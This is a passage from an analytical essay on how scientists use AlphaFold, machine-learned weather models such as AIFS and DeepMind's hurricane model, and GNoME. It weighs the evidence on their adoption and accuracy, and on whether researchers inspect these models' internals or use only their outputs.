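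This check doesn't deal with the timing of adoption. A biologist may start citing AlphaFold because she has just decided to solve a difficult structure, which she will submit if the project succeeds. Her output would then rise after her first citation even if AlphaFold had made no difference. The two authors accept that they can't rule out influences that change over time. Their matching of laboratories was also imperfect, since those that adopted AlphaFold had already been submitting more structures on average.

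The small rise in publications is even weaker evidence. Publication counts already differed in a repeat of the analysis that used false, earlier adoption dates, so part of the rise probably began before anyone in the group had used AlphaFold. The 5.1 per cent figure for laboratories is also only weakly significant.

Citations are also an imperfect record of use, because some people use the database without citing it and others cite it without using it. Researchers who cited AlphaFold only as background also submitted noticeably more structures, which suggests that using the program didn't cause the whole increase. The result for first structures of a protein is more convincing because it appears almost entirely among people who cited AlphaFold as a method. The analysis also counts anyone who has cited AlphaFold once as an adopter from then on, which probably overstates use, according to the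 paper.

Citation counts also don't distinguish microscope AI from other uses of AlphaFold, because a researcher who inspects the model's internal activity cites the same core papers as one who downloads a structure. They therefore can't show how many users treated the model as a black box, let alone why.

### The choice of proteins

A tool can also change what scientists decide to study. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, looked for such a change across structural biology, using 245,396 structures from the Protein Data Bank. Of the structures submitted in 2024, 20.5 per cent belong to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. Adoption grew very fast at first and then levelled off, as it did for many earlier tools.

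This figure helps to explain how adopters could submit 45 per cent more structures while Hill and Stein saw almost no change in the total. Suppose adopters account for a fifth of all new structures, and would have produced about 31 per cent fewer without AlphaFold (1/1.45 as many). The total would then be only about 7 per cent higher than otherwise, which would be easy to miss in figures that vary from quarter to quarter. Both results could also occur if AlphaFold had no effect on the number of structures and adopters would have submitted more anyway.

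To measure novelty, Sun and colleagues grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70 per cent identical. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had submitted one from the same group more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures in each project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out, though it didn't clearly rise, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the level projected from the old trend. That projection extends the earlier decline in a straight line, which couldn't continue indefinitely because a share can't fall below zero.

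Two further findings suggest that AlphaFold deserves the credit. Papers that cite it covered 38.3 per cent more novel sequences than other papers from the same period, and the trend among the other papers didn't change. But predictions are most useful to people studying unfamiliar proteins, so we would expect AlphaFold's users to work on such proteins even if it hadn't changed anyone's plans.

The better reason is that the decline halted mainly among proteins for which AlphaFold's average confidence was at least 70, and hardly at all among the rest. This comparison doesn't depend on citations. Any other cause would have had to favour the same proteins at the same time. Sun and colleagues can't exclude other new AI tools or the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic, but neither explains the pattern so directly.

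Crystallographers judge a finished structure partly by its R-free, a measure of how badly it disagrees with the X-ray data. Structures from papers citing AlphaFold had higher R-free values than other structures, but they also came from blurrier, lower-resolution data. When Sun and colleagues compared structures of equal resolution, the difference vanished. Resolution depends mostly on the crystal and the imaging, which a prediction can hardly affect, so AlphaFold's users were apparently attempting harder proteins and fitting them about as well as anyone else would have.

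Hill and Stein studied AlphaFold's wider effect by comparing proteins, so they didn't have to decide which researchers had adopted it. A prediction added little for a protein whose structure experimenters had already solved, but it was often the first detailed picture of an unsolved one. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and left out papers that reported structures. Research on the unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how they counted papers that covered several proteins. Before 2021, research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates.

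Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in 248,191 biomedical papers that drew on structural knowledge, which they identified with the help of a language model. By 2025, the share of these papers studying a gene whose protein structure nobody had solved was 5.58 percentage points above its earlier trend. When they used other papers about genes for comparison, they estimated a difference of 5.22 points.

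The effect hasn't clearly reached drug discovery. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug, and saw no significant shift towards proteins whose structures only AlphaFold had solved. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. Hill and Stein suggest a plausible reason for the lack of a clear shift. Before chemists look for a molecule that blocks a protein, biologists have to find out what the protein does and show that it matters in a disease, which they can't do from its shape alone.

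### From a predicted structure to an explanation

A prediction can help with that work by suggesting what to test. Hill and Stein describe a case from the lab of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group had found a protein called Bouncer on the egg's surface and shown that fertilisation fails without it, but they didn't know how Bouncer recognised sperm.

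AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose structure nobody had solved and which had no known role in reproduction. Using this prediction, Pauli's team hypothesised that Tmem81 joins two other proteins on the sperm to form a complex that Bouncer recognises. Further experiments supported this, and the team published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

The result is the kind of explanation biologists want. It shows what the parts are, how they fit together, and what to disrupt to stop fertilisation. Pauli's team reached it without examining the model's internals. They could treat the prediction as a hypothesis in Duede's sense because the evidence for the finding came from the experiments.

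Inspecting the network might have shown the researchers which evolutionary patterns led AlphaFold to its answer. That could have been useful if they had been choosing among many predictions and could test only a few. But once they had run the experiments, they had better evidence about sperm and eggs than inspection could have given them. The case supports the view that inspecting a model often adds less once researchers have its outputs. We can't tell from this case how often that is true, because it comes from a retrospective on AlphaFold's successes, and nobody has counted the predicted structures that led other laboratories to test false hypotheses.

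### More proteins, fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues studied AI use across the sciences in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They concluded that scientists who use AI do well individually, while research as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. This seems to contradict the evidence on AlphaFold.

Sun and colleagues offer a simple model that could reconcile them. Let z be how far a project lies from what people already know, and let h(z) be the researcher's estimate of its chance of success. The benefit of an AI tool for that project is the ratio

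r(z) = h_after(z) / h_before(z).

The tool draws people towards unfamiliar projects if r rises with z, because it helps most with those, and back to familiar ones if r falls with z.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a familiar protein offers an 80 per cent chance of a result worth 100, and an unfamiliar one a 20 per cent chance of a result worth 300. If both cost the same to study, a researcher who compares the expected values, 80 and 60, will choose the familiar protein. If a tool raises the chances to 88 and 40 per cent, the expected values become 88 and 120, and she switches to the unfamiliar one. If a different tool instead raises the chances to 96 and 22 per cent, both expected values still rise, to 96 and 66, but the gap widens and she has even more reason to choose the familiar protein.

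AlphaFold plausibly favours unfamiliar projects, because it can predict a protein well even when no similar structure is known. Many other scientific AI tools work best where data are plentiful. If those tools are more common, science as a whole could narrow while structural biology doesn't. Sun and colleagues show that this is possible, but they haven't measured r for the tools in other fields.

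Sun and colleagues count how many different proteins people study, whereas Hao and colleagues look at the range of topics. AlphaFold could have led biologists to study a much wider variety of proteins while more and more of them asked the same kind of question about each one, the kind that a predicted structure helps to answer. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson concede that their results don't rule out a drift towards problems that suit AI.

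If predicted structures lead biologists to ask mostly questions about structure, fewer of them will look for knowledge that might be found only inside a model. Low demand for inspecting models would then be partly a result of using AlphaFold.

### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company founded in 2021. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Most users run it through the AlphaFold Server, a website for non-commercial research. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the server had produced more than 8 million predictions by November 2025.

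A biologist who uses a website of this kind submits a sequence and receives a structure. She can't inspect the network because she can't record its activity, which she would need to fit a probe or train a sparse autoencoder. Academic researchers can apply to DeepMind for AlphaFold 3's weights, but only for non-commercial work. This lets some university groups inspect the network but excludes drug companies, which might have the strongest financial reasons to pay for inspection.

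Isomorphic Labs has since built what Hassabis and colleagues call a "unified drug design engine", which it uses to design its own medicines. Outsiders don't have the model's weights, so they can't inspect it. The company's scientists could, but they would have good commercial reasons not to publish anything valuable they found. The absence of published discoveries from inspecting such a model is therefore very weak evidence that there was nothing to discover.

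AlphaFold 2 is a better test because DeepMind released it openly, and outside researchers have been able to run it on their own computers since 2021. They have had the access needed to look inside it, though they may have lacked the methods, money or interest.

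## Weather forecasting: learned models beside physical ones

Biologists never had a practical way to calculate the shapes of most proteins from the laws of physics, so there was no serious alternative to AlphaFold that people understood. Weather forecasters had for decades used models based on the equations that govern the atmosphere, so when learned models arrived, forecasters could compare the two kinds every day. Several leading forecasting centres now run both.

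### Two ways to step forward in time

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, runs one of the best physical models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). A forecast begins with an analysis, the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, land and ocean (ECMWF, *Integrated Forecasting System*). Because observations leave large gaps, ECMWF combines them with a recent short forecast, a process called data assimilation. It uses around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, boats, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025).

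The model then moves the analysis forward in many short steps. If x(t) lists the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a grid, each step has roughly the form

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · F(x(t)),

where F gives the rates of change that physical laws imply. Clouds and other processes smaller than the grid need approximate formulas, so even this model isn't pure physics. But meteorologists know what every term in it stands for.

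A learned model replaces F with a neural network and takes much longer steps. ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), computes

x(t + 6h) = f(x(t), x(t − 6h))

and then uses the result as the starting point for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, explain how they trained f. They first fitted the network to the weather of 1979 to 2022, minimising the squared error of its six-hour predictions. They then trained it to forecast from its own earlier predictions, over gradually longer periods of up to three days. The whole process took about three days, and the finished model produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

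The past weather in the first stage comes from ERA5, a reconstruction (or "reanalysis") that ECMWF made by applying one version of the IFS to decades of old observations. DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather also learned from ERA5, and ECMWF started their forecasts from the IFS analysis. ECMWF states that it used no observations to train the latest ensemble version of AIFS. A learned model can still beat the physical model that produced its data, because each state in ERA5 reflects observations from that moment, which no earlier forecast could have used. But extracting knowledge from such a network might only recover physics that people had already put into the IFS.

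### Into daily service

ECMWF began running other organisations' learned models in 2023, and that October it started publishing test forecasts from its own model, AIFS, four times a day. On 25 February 2025 it added AIFS Single, which produces one forecast at a time, to its operational service, with round-the-clock support. On 1 July 2025 it added AIFS ENS, which produces an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of weather that might occur.

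On 12 May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS and both versions of AIFS (ECMWF, 2026). It also stopped running four outside models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models* that these were increasingly out of date. Pangu-Weather and Aurora didn't forecast rain, for example, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to newer models. National weather services had also begun to supply their own learned models. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has one called AIGFS and an ensemble called AIGEFS.

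ECMWF announced that AIFS Single outperformed the best physical models by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. ECMWF (2025) reported the same maximum gain for AIFS ENS and said it was more than ten times faster than the physical system. ECMWF also claims that both versions use about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. That figure excludes training, and the learned models still need an analysis from the physical system. NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model needs 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of the physical one.

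The learned models have coarser grids, with a spacing of 28 km for AIFS Single and 31 km for AIFS ENS, compared with 9 km for the IFS. ECMWF calls its physical ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the ocean and land.

Training on squared error also blurs a forecast. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and will raise the wind there by 40 km/h. A forecast that puts the storm at A is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 40 km/h at both towns, so its expected squared error is ½ × (40² + 40²) = 1,600. A forecast of an extra 20 km/h at both towns always has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. The blurred forecast has half the expected squared error, although it describes weather that can't happen. Shmueli's warning that the best predictor need not be the truest model applies here even with unlimited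 data.

Rain caused more trouble. Moldovan and colleagues found that an earlier AIFS often predicted negative amounts of rain. It also produced too much drizzle and too few heavy downpours, and sometimes its forecast of convective rain, the kind that falls from rising warm air, exceeded its forecast of all rain. They discovered these faults by looking at forecast maps and comparing the totals with measurements from weather stations. Their remedy was to add a final layer to the network that turns negative rain into zero and computes convective rain as

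convective rain = H(c) × total rain,

where c is the network's raw output and H forces it to lie between 0 and 1. The change improved the rain forecasts as well as removing impossible values. The engineers had to supply the rule themselves, and they have not yet added rules that conserve mass or energy.

### When the physical model changed

ECMWF's upgrade in May 2026 revealed some of what the learned models had picked up in training. Before the change, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran each model for two months from both the old and the new analysis. With the new analysis, the physical model's forecasts improved, those of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet stayed about as good, and those of GraphCast, Aurora and the existing AIFS got worse. The last three had all been through a final stage of training on recent IFS data, which normally improves forecasts but had also made these models sensitive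 to the details of a particular analysis.

Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF removed most of this increase by training the new version on trial data from the upgraded IFS, though Arctic temperature forecasts were still slightly worse.

Only ECMWF's way of estimating the atmosphere's state had changed, so GraphCast and AIFS had learned some features specific to the old analysis along with the behaviour of the weather. This is close to Sullivan's link uncertainty, and better tools for inspecting the models wouldn't remove it. A researcher who found a regularity inside GraphCast would have to check it against observations to learn whether it came from the atmosphere or from the IFS.

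### Hurricane forecasts

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), which forecasts tropical storms for the US National Weather Service, began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that in 2026 the NHC added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which blend the forecasts of several models.

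DeepMind uses the same model for hurricanes as for everyday weather. In Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry explains that the model starts from ECMWF's analysis and that DeepMind trained it on ERA5 and historical storm records. The records matter because ERA5 is too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. AIFS forecast storm tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill at forecasting intensity (maximum wind speed). In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut AIFS's intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. So far the correction applies only to the single forecast.

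NHC has a long-established way to judge such models. Every six hours during a storm, it forecasts the position and intensity for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as

s = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline assumes that a storm will carry on much as it has been moving and as past storms have moved. NHC's official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 had a skill of 72 per cent at 48 hours, so their errors were 72 per cent smaller than the baseline's.

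The table compares DeepMind's forecasts with the official ones, which human forecasters write after consulting many models. The 2025 results come from Cangialosi and colleagues. The 2026 results come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, as reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

| Season and region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
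| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | Official better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours | Official among the best throughout; DeepMind behind regional hurricane models from 60 hours |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and eastern and central Pacific | DeepMind better, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days | About equal; a consensus aid did best |

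In the 2025 hurricane season, ECMWF's physical model was nearly as skilful as DeepMind's model at four and five days. Some press accounts made the gap between learned and physical models look larger by comparing DeepMind's model with the GFS, the main American physical model, which had its worst hurricane season in more than twenty years. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports preliminary five-day track errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the GFS. NHC's own average error at five days was 162 nautical miles, over a slightly different set of forecasts.

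The lead in 2026 is harder to dismiss, although Franklin's figures cover only part of the season and leave out ECMWF's models. DeepMind also reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times.

In October 2026, physical models initially showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model showed it heading for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) had followed DeepMind's forecast closely from the center's first advisory, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. But KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that NHC's blended forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's on intensity.

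The track results resemble Gwern's account of advanced chess, since the model by itself now has smaller errors than experts who can consult it. But NHC's experts accept some loss of accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is a poor basis for ordering an evacuation. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller overall, but its forecasts jumped around, and Franklin thought NHC had settled on the right track sooner. These results don't test whether microscope AI could match an agent, because the forecasters had learned nothing from the inside of the model.

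### Scores in place of explanations

NHC came to rely on DeepMind's model within months. *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (Norcross, 2026) reports that Google first let forecasters run the model on past storms, and that the forecasters then watched it through a live season. By 25 August 2025, Franklin had scored its forecasts for that month's Hurricane Erin, and Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that these forecasts were the best available for the first three days.

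In October 2025, the National Hurricane Center predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5, the highest category. It had never before made that prediction for a storm still in Category 1. Its forecasters named DeepMind's model as a reason for their confidence, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm about three days after the forecast.

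NHC decided to follow DeepMind's model on Isaias without needing an explanation of the model's reasoning. Its director, Michael Brennan, cited the model's reliability so far and the steadiness of the AI forecasts while the physical models disagreed. He didn't refer to how the model worked inside, though NHC's forecasters knew more about it than an ordinary user would because the centre had worked on it with Google.

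Weather forecasters can work this way because they learn quickly and easily whether a forecast was right. The National Hurricane Center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025 and could check each one against observations within five days. Its *Forecast Verification* page lists individual errors back to 1970, so forecasters can compare a new model with a long record. Checking one of AlphaFold's structures, by contrast, may take months of laboratory work.

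Inspecting a model could help a forecaster decide whether to trust it, but scoring its forecasts for a season already does that for much less money. Forecasters' reliance on models nobody has explained is therefore poor evidence that extracting knowledge from them is too difficult.

Past scores are a limited guide to future performance, though. The 538 forecasts are far from independent, since successive forecasts of one storm tend to share errors, and the Atlantic had only 13 named storms that year. Both DeepMind and Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science and operations officer, warned against drawing conclusions from Melissa alone. A good record may also stop applying when the system that supplies a model's inputs changes, as happened to GraphCast when ECMWF upgraded the IFS. Past scores also give little assurance about a storm unlike any in the training data, so researchers have tested learned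 models on idealised and unprecedented storms.

### Checking the physics from outside

A learned model can also score well on ordinary weather and still have a physical fault. Warm air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at high altitude, sinks in the subtropics and returns near the surface. This loop, the Hadley circulation, produces the trade winds and many of the world's deserts. Meteorologists can check whether a learned model reproduces it by averaging the vertical winds in its forecasts and plotting them by latitude and height.

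Clare and colleagues compared how air rises and sinks in two versions of AIFS Single. In the old version, the rising and sinking air did not form proper cells, and the vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 produces clear cells of about the right strength. This improvement did not directly raise the model's scores, so the old version had been forecasting well while getting a major feature of the atmosphere wrong.

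One possible reason is that the engineers deliberately gave vertical winds little weight in training, so errors in them added very little to the network's training loss if its temperatures and horizontal winds were accurate.

The check used only outputs. Because a weather model returns a full picture of the atmosphere, meteorologists can check whether its winds, pressures and temperatures are consistent with one another, much as they would with real observations. They could check far less if a model returned only a hurricane's track. Inspecting a model's internals is therefore less necessary for finding faults in weather models than in many other predictors. But checking outputs reveals only the faults that somebody knows to look for. In this case, ECMWF's scientists knew from theory exactly what a Hadley circulation should look like.

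### What forecasters ask for

Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). Each forecaster looked at one of two experimental tools. One used a neural network to predict the form thunderstorms would take, and the other used a random forest to predict severe hail.

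Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information about a tool as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for when they were getting to know the tool and once for everyday use. At least half rated seven kinds essential in both situations, including how the tool scores, how it compares with other guidance, how it fails and what its inputs are. At least half also rated it essential, while getting to know a tool, to learn how it produces its output, what data its developers trained it on, and why it works or fails. Fewer than half rated these essential for everyday use.

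Two other items on the list came closer to inspecting the tool itself: how it weighs each input, and which information mattered most to its output, perhaps shown as a heat map. Fewer than half of the forecasters rated either item essential in either situation.

In the interviews, the forecasters read about their tool and thought aloud. Its scores made 14 of the 16 trust it more and none trust it less, and a description of the AI technique raised the trust of 13. One forecaster who worked in operations saw no need to know what was inside a model that performed well. Another wouldn't trust a black box without understanding it and seeing it in action, but said that the details mattered less once trust had formed. This second forecaster's rating of the hail tool rose from 2 to 8 out of 10 during the interview, but they still wanted personal experience with it.

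They asked for both explanations and track records, but a developer could put most of the explanations they wanted in a manual. Some also said when they wanted them. One asked that training before the storm season cover how the tool worked, so that it wasn't something to consult on the day of a severe storm. Of the explanations they wanted, only why a tool works or fails might require studying its internals.

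*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) draws on 29 interviews held up to July 2023. It found that some forecasters cared less about how a product was built than about how well it scored and whether it helped them. Sixteen of the interviews were the ones Cains and colleagues had used, so the study does not independently confirm theirs. Both studies also recorded what forecasters said about small experimental tools, before NHC had any learned model in operation, and people don't always act as they say they will.

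More recent comments suggest that meteorologists still want explanations. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that DeepMind's success "makes us a little uncomfortable", because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right. Lowry called such models a black box whether their forecasts succeed or fail. According to Freedman, Hogsett said forecasters were getting used to trusting AI models that they understood less well than traditional ones.

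If McNoldy's unease is common, many forecasters would welcome an explanation along with an accurate forecast. Nobody has yet offered them forecasts that include explanations and are just as accurate.

### Why the physical model stays

ECMWF has kept investing heavily in its physical model even after AIFS began to beat it. The May 2026 upgrade introduced a new model of the ocean and sea ice and a better treatment of heavy rain. This continued investment suggests that scientists have not simply given up understanding for prediction.

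An organisation that cared only about accurate forecasts would still keep the physical model. It provides the starting point for every AIFS forecast and the data AIFS is trained on, and its own forecasts are much more detailed. It also helps NHC, because a blend of models with different weaknesses is usually more accurate than any one of them. Keeping it is therefore weak evidence that forecasters value understanding for its own sake.

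Learned weather models depend heavily on understanding that people already had. Physicists wrote the equations behind ERA5, engineers added the rules about rain, and meteorologists used theory to recognise a faulty Hadley circulation. This is evidence against the claim that prediction has replaced understanding in weather science. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that people use learned models for their outputs and rarely inspect them, because none of this understanding came from inside a network. Meteorologists may feel less need to inspect AIFS because they already have a good theory of most weather.

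One place to look for new knowledge is where a learned model beats existing theory. Meteorologists have argued that forecasting a hurricane's intensity requires fine detail about its core, yet DeepMind's model matched or beat specialised physical models in the Atlantic in 2025 without such detail. Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find subtle patterns in historical records that people couldn't extract by themselves. Perhaps a storm's surroundings and recent history determine its strength more than meteorologists had thought. The NHC's older statistical models already use this information with some success, so the idea wouldn't be entirely new.

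Researchers have begun to study GraphCast's internals with sparse autoencoders, and they could use the same method on a model that forecasts hurricane intensity well. If they found a pattern, they could change the relevant conditions in a physical hurricane model, run the storm again and see whether its strength changed as expected. Most biologists who use AlphaFold have no such simulation and would have to test an idea extracted from the model in the laboratory.

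## GNoME and the use made of predicted materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had predicted hundreds of thousands of crystals. Chemists are known to have made only a tiny fraction of them, mostly without GNoME's help, while biologists have used AlphaFold's predictions in thousands of papers. A hurricane forecast can be checked within days, but a predicted crystal can go untested for decades because someone has to make it first and often nobody has a reason to try.

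### Energy and the convex hull

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks, called GNoME, to predict the energy of a crystal. The network represents each atom as a node with a set of numbers and links nearby atoms. Over several rounds, it updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, and a final layer computes the energy from the result. The training energies came from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave in a solid. DFT is too slow to run on billions of candidates, so GNoME is a fast substitute for a calculation that physicists already know how to do.

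A crystal's energy doesn't show by itself whether the crystal is stable. That depends on whether its atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other crystals. Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. Its energy is −400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, measured from the pure elements, which count as zero. A candidate A₃B could break up into two atoms of A and one unit of AB, with an average energy of

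(2 × 0 + 2 × (−400)) / 4 = −200 meV per atom.

If A₃B has an energy of −180 meV, it is 20 meV above this mixture and will tend to break up. At −230 meV, it is 30 meV below and counts as stable.

On a graph of energy against the proportion of B, the convex hull is the boundary formed by straight lines joining the stable crystals. It gives the lowest energy a mixture of them can have at each proportion. For a stable crystal with energy E and composition x, E − C(x) is negative, where C(x) is the hull's energy at x, calculated without that crystal.

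Discovering a new crystal can make a known one count as unstable. Suppose A₇B has an energy of −110 meV per atom and counts as stable because a mixture of A and AB has an energy of −100. If A₃B is then discovered at −230, a mixture of A and A₃B has an energy of −115, so A₇B is now 5 meV per atom above the hull. "Stable" therefore means stable against the competitors that somebody has calculated. GNoME's discoveries moved at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials off the hull in this way, and Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to do the same to some of GNoME's materials.

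### Six rounds of prediction and calculation

Merchant and colleagues started with a network trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database. Over the whole project, they generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. Ten networks estimated each candidate's energy, and the researchers ran DFT calculations on the candidates that looked stable or nearly so. The results became training data for the next round, and the stable crystals became starting points for more substitutions. A second set of networks used only chemical formulas, and the researchers then tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

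Over six rounds, the error of the networks that used structures fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. The share of their predicted stable crystals that DFT confirmed rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. For the networks that used only formulas, that share rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent.

The researchers also loosened some of the chemical rules for proposing candidates. For example, a strict rule that electric charges must balance would exclude Li₁₅Si₄, a real compound. Looser rules widened the search but left DFT as the main protection against implausible chemistry.

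The GNoME team reported 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the materials in earlier databases. Many of these were unstable relative to other new structures, which left 381,000 new crystals on the final hull, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before. When recalculated with a more accurate version of DFT, 84 per cent of the new two- and three-element crystals were still stable. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) told the public that the stable materials "could power future technologies".

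Experimenters had independently made 736 of the 381,000 crystals on GNoME's list. This is good evidence that the method can find real compounds, because GNoME's starting data dated from 2021 and the matches were with experimental records. But the experimenters hadn't used the list, so the figure doesn't measure how much GNoME's predictions are used. The 0.2 per cent that had been made isn't a success rate either, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

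### New, credible and useful

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri assessed the GNoME list. They asked whether each compound was new, could plausibly be made, and might be useful. They looked through the first 250 entries in a public selection of about 2,000, then picked ten at random from the full list, which by then had 384,870 entries.

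Some entries were chemically bizarre. TbSmF₃₀, for example, contains far more fluorine than its two metals can bind, and much of the fluorine sits in the crystal as F₂ molecules. About 11 per cent of the entries would be almost impossible to use because they contain one of six highly radioactive elements. One of these is actinium, and a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of it.

A more common problem was disorder, which means that atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The DFT calculations treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed place. In a furnace, atoms of similar elements tend to mix. If two elements share a set of positions half and half, random mixing lowers the free energy by

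kT ln 2 per position,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin this is about 60 meV, so an ordered arrangement will survive only if the order itself saves roughly that much.

GNoME predicts that terbium and samarium occupy separate positions in TbSmSeO₂, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. If the two elements mix, the material is a variant of a structure that chemists have known for decades. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports that rearranging the elements in 23 GNoME entries raised the energy by a median of only 0.1 meV per atom, compared with 36 meV in experimental crystals. The predicted order therefore does little to stabilize most of these entries. All 23 had already failed a plausibility test, so the problem is probably smaller in the list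 as a whole.

However, the symmetry of the crystals suggests that the problem is widespread. Separating similar elements makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list cover about a third of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among experimental crystals lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of known structures.

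Cheetham and Seshadri traced all ten of their random entries to structures already on record, usually with higher symmetry. The sample is small, but if they matched the structures correctly, it implies with 95 per cent confidence that at least 74 per cent of the list resembles something known. Such entries can still be new compounds, because chemists count a new combination of elements in a familiar structure as one. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) finds many such combinations in a sample of 5,000 entries that DeepMind released. Only 3.6 per cent used a set of elements found in any experimental formula since 1980, but 76.8 per cent used familiar proportions. DeepMind selected that sample by a rule it hasn't fully described, so the rest of the list may be less unusual.

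Cheetham and Seshadri thought the approach sound and the overall compositions credible, but they objected to calling the entries materials, a word they reserve for useful compounds. Even the proposed battery electrolytes contained ions that usually break down at a battery's voltages. Merchant and colleagues had themselves listed disorder and synthesis as open problems. The criticism therefore applies less to GNoME's energies than to the claim that hundreds of thousands of low-energy crystals are new materials.

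### The A-Lab dispute

*Nature* published the GNoME paper on the same day as a paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. A-Lab's robots mix and heat powders and record how the products scatter X-rays, and software uses these records to identify the products. The A-Lab paper reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the researchers checked them against DeepMind's data, so this was only partly a test of GNoME.

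*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 products that the laboratory had classed as full successes.

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
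| The structure used in the analysis differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the elements were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

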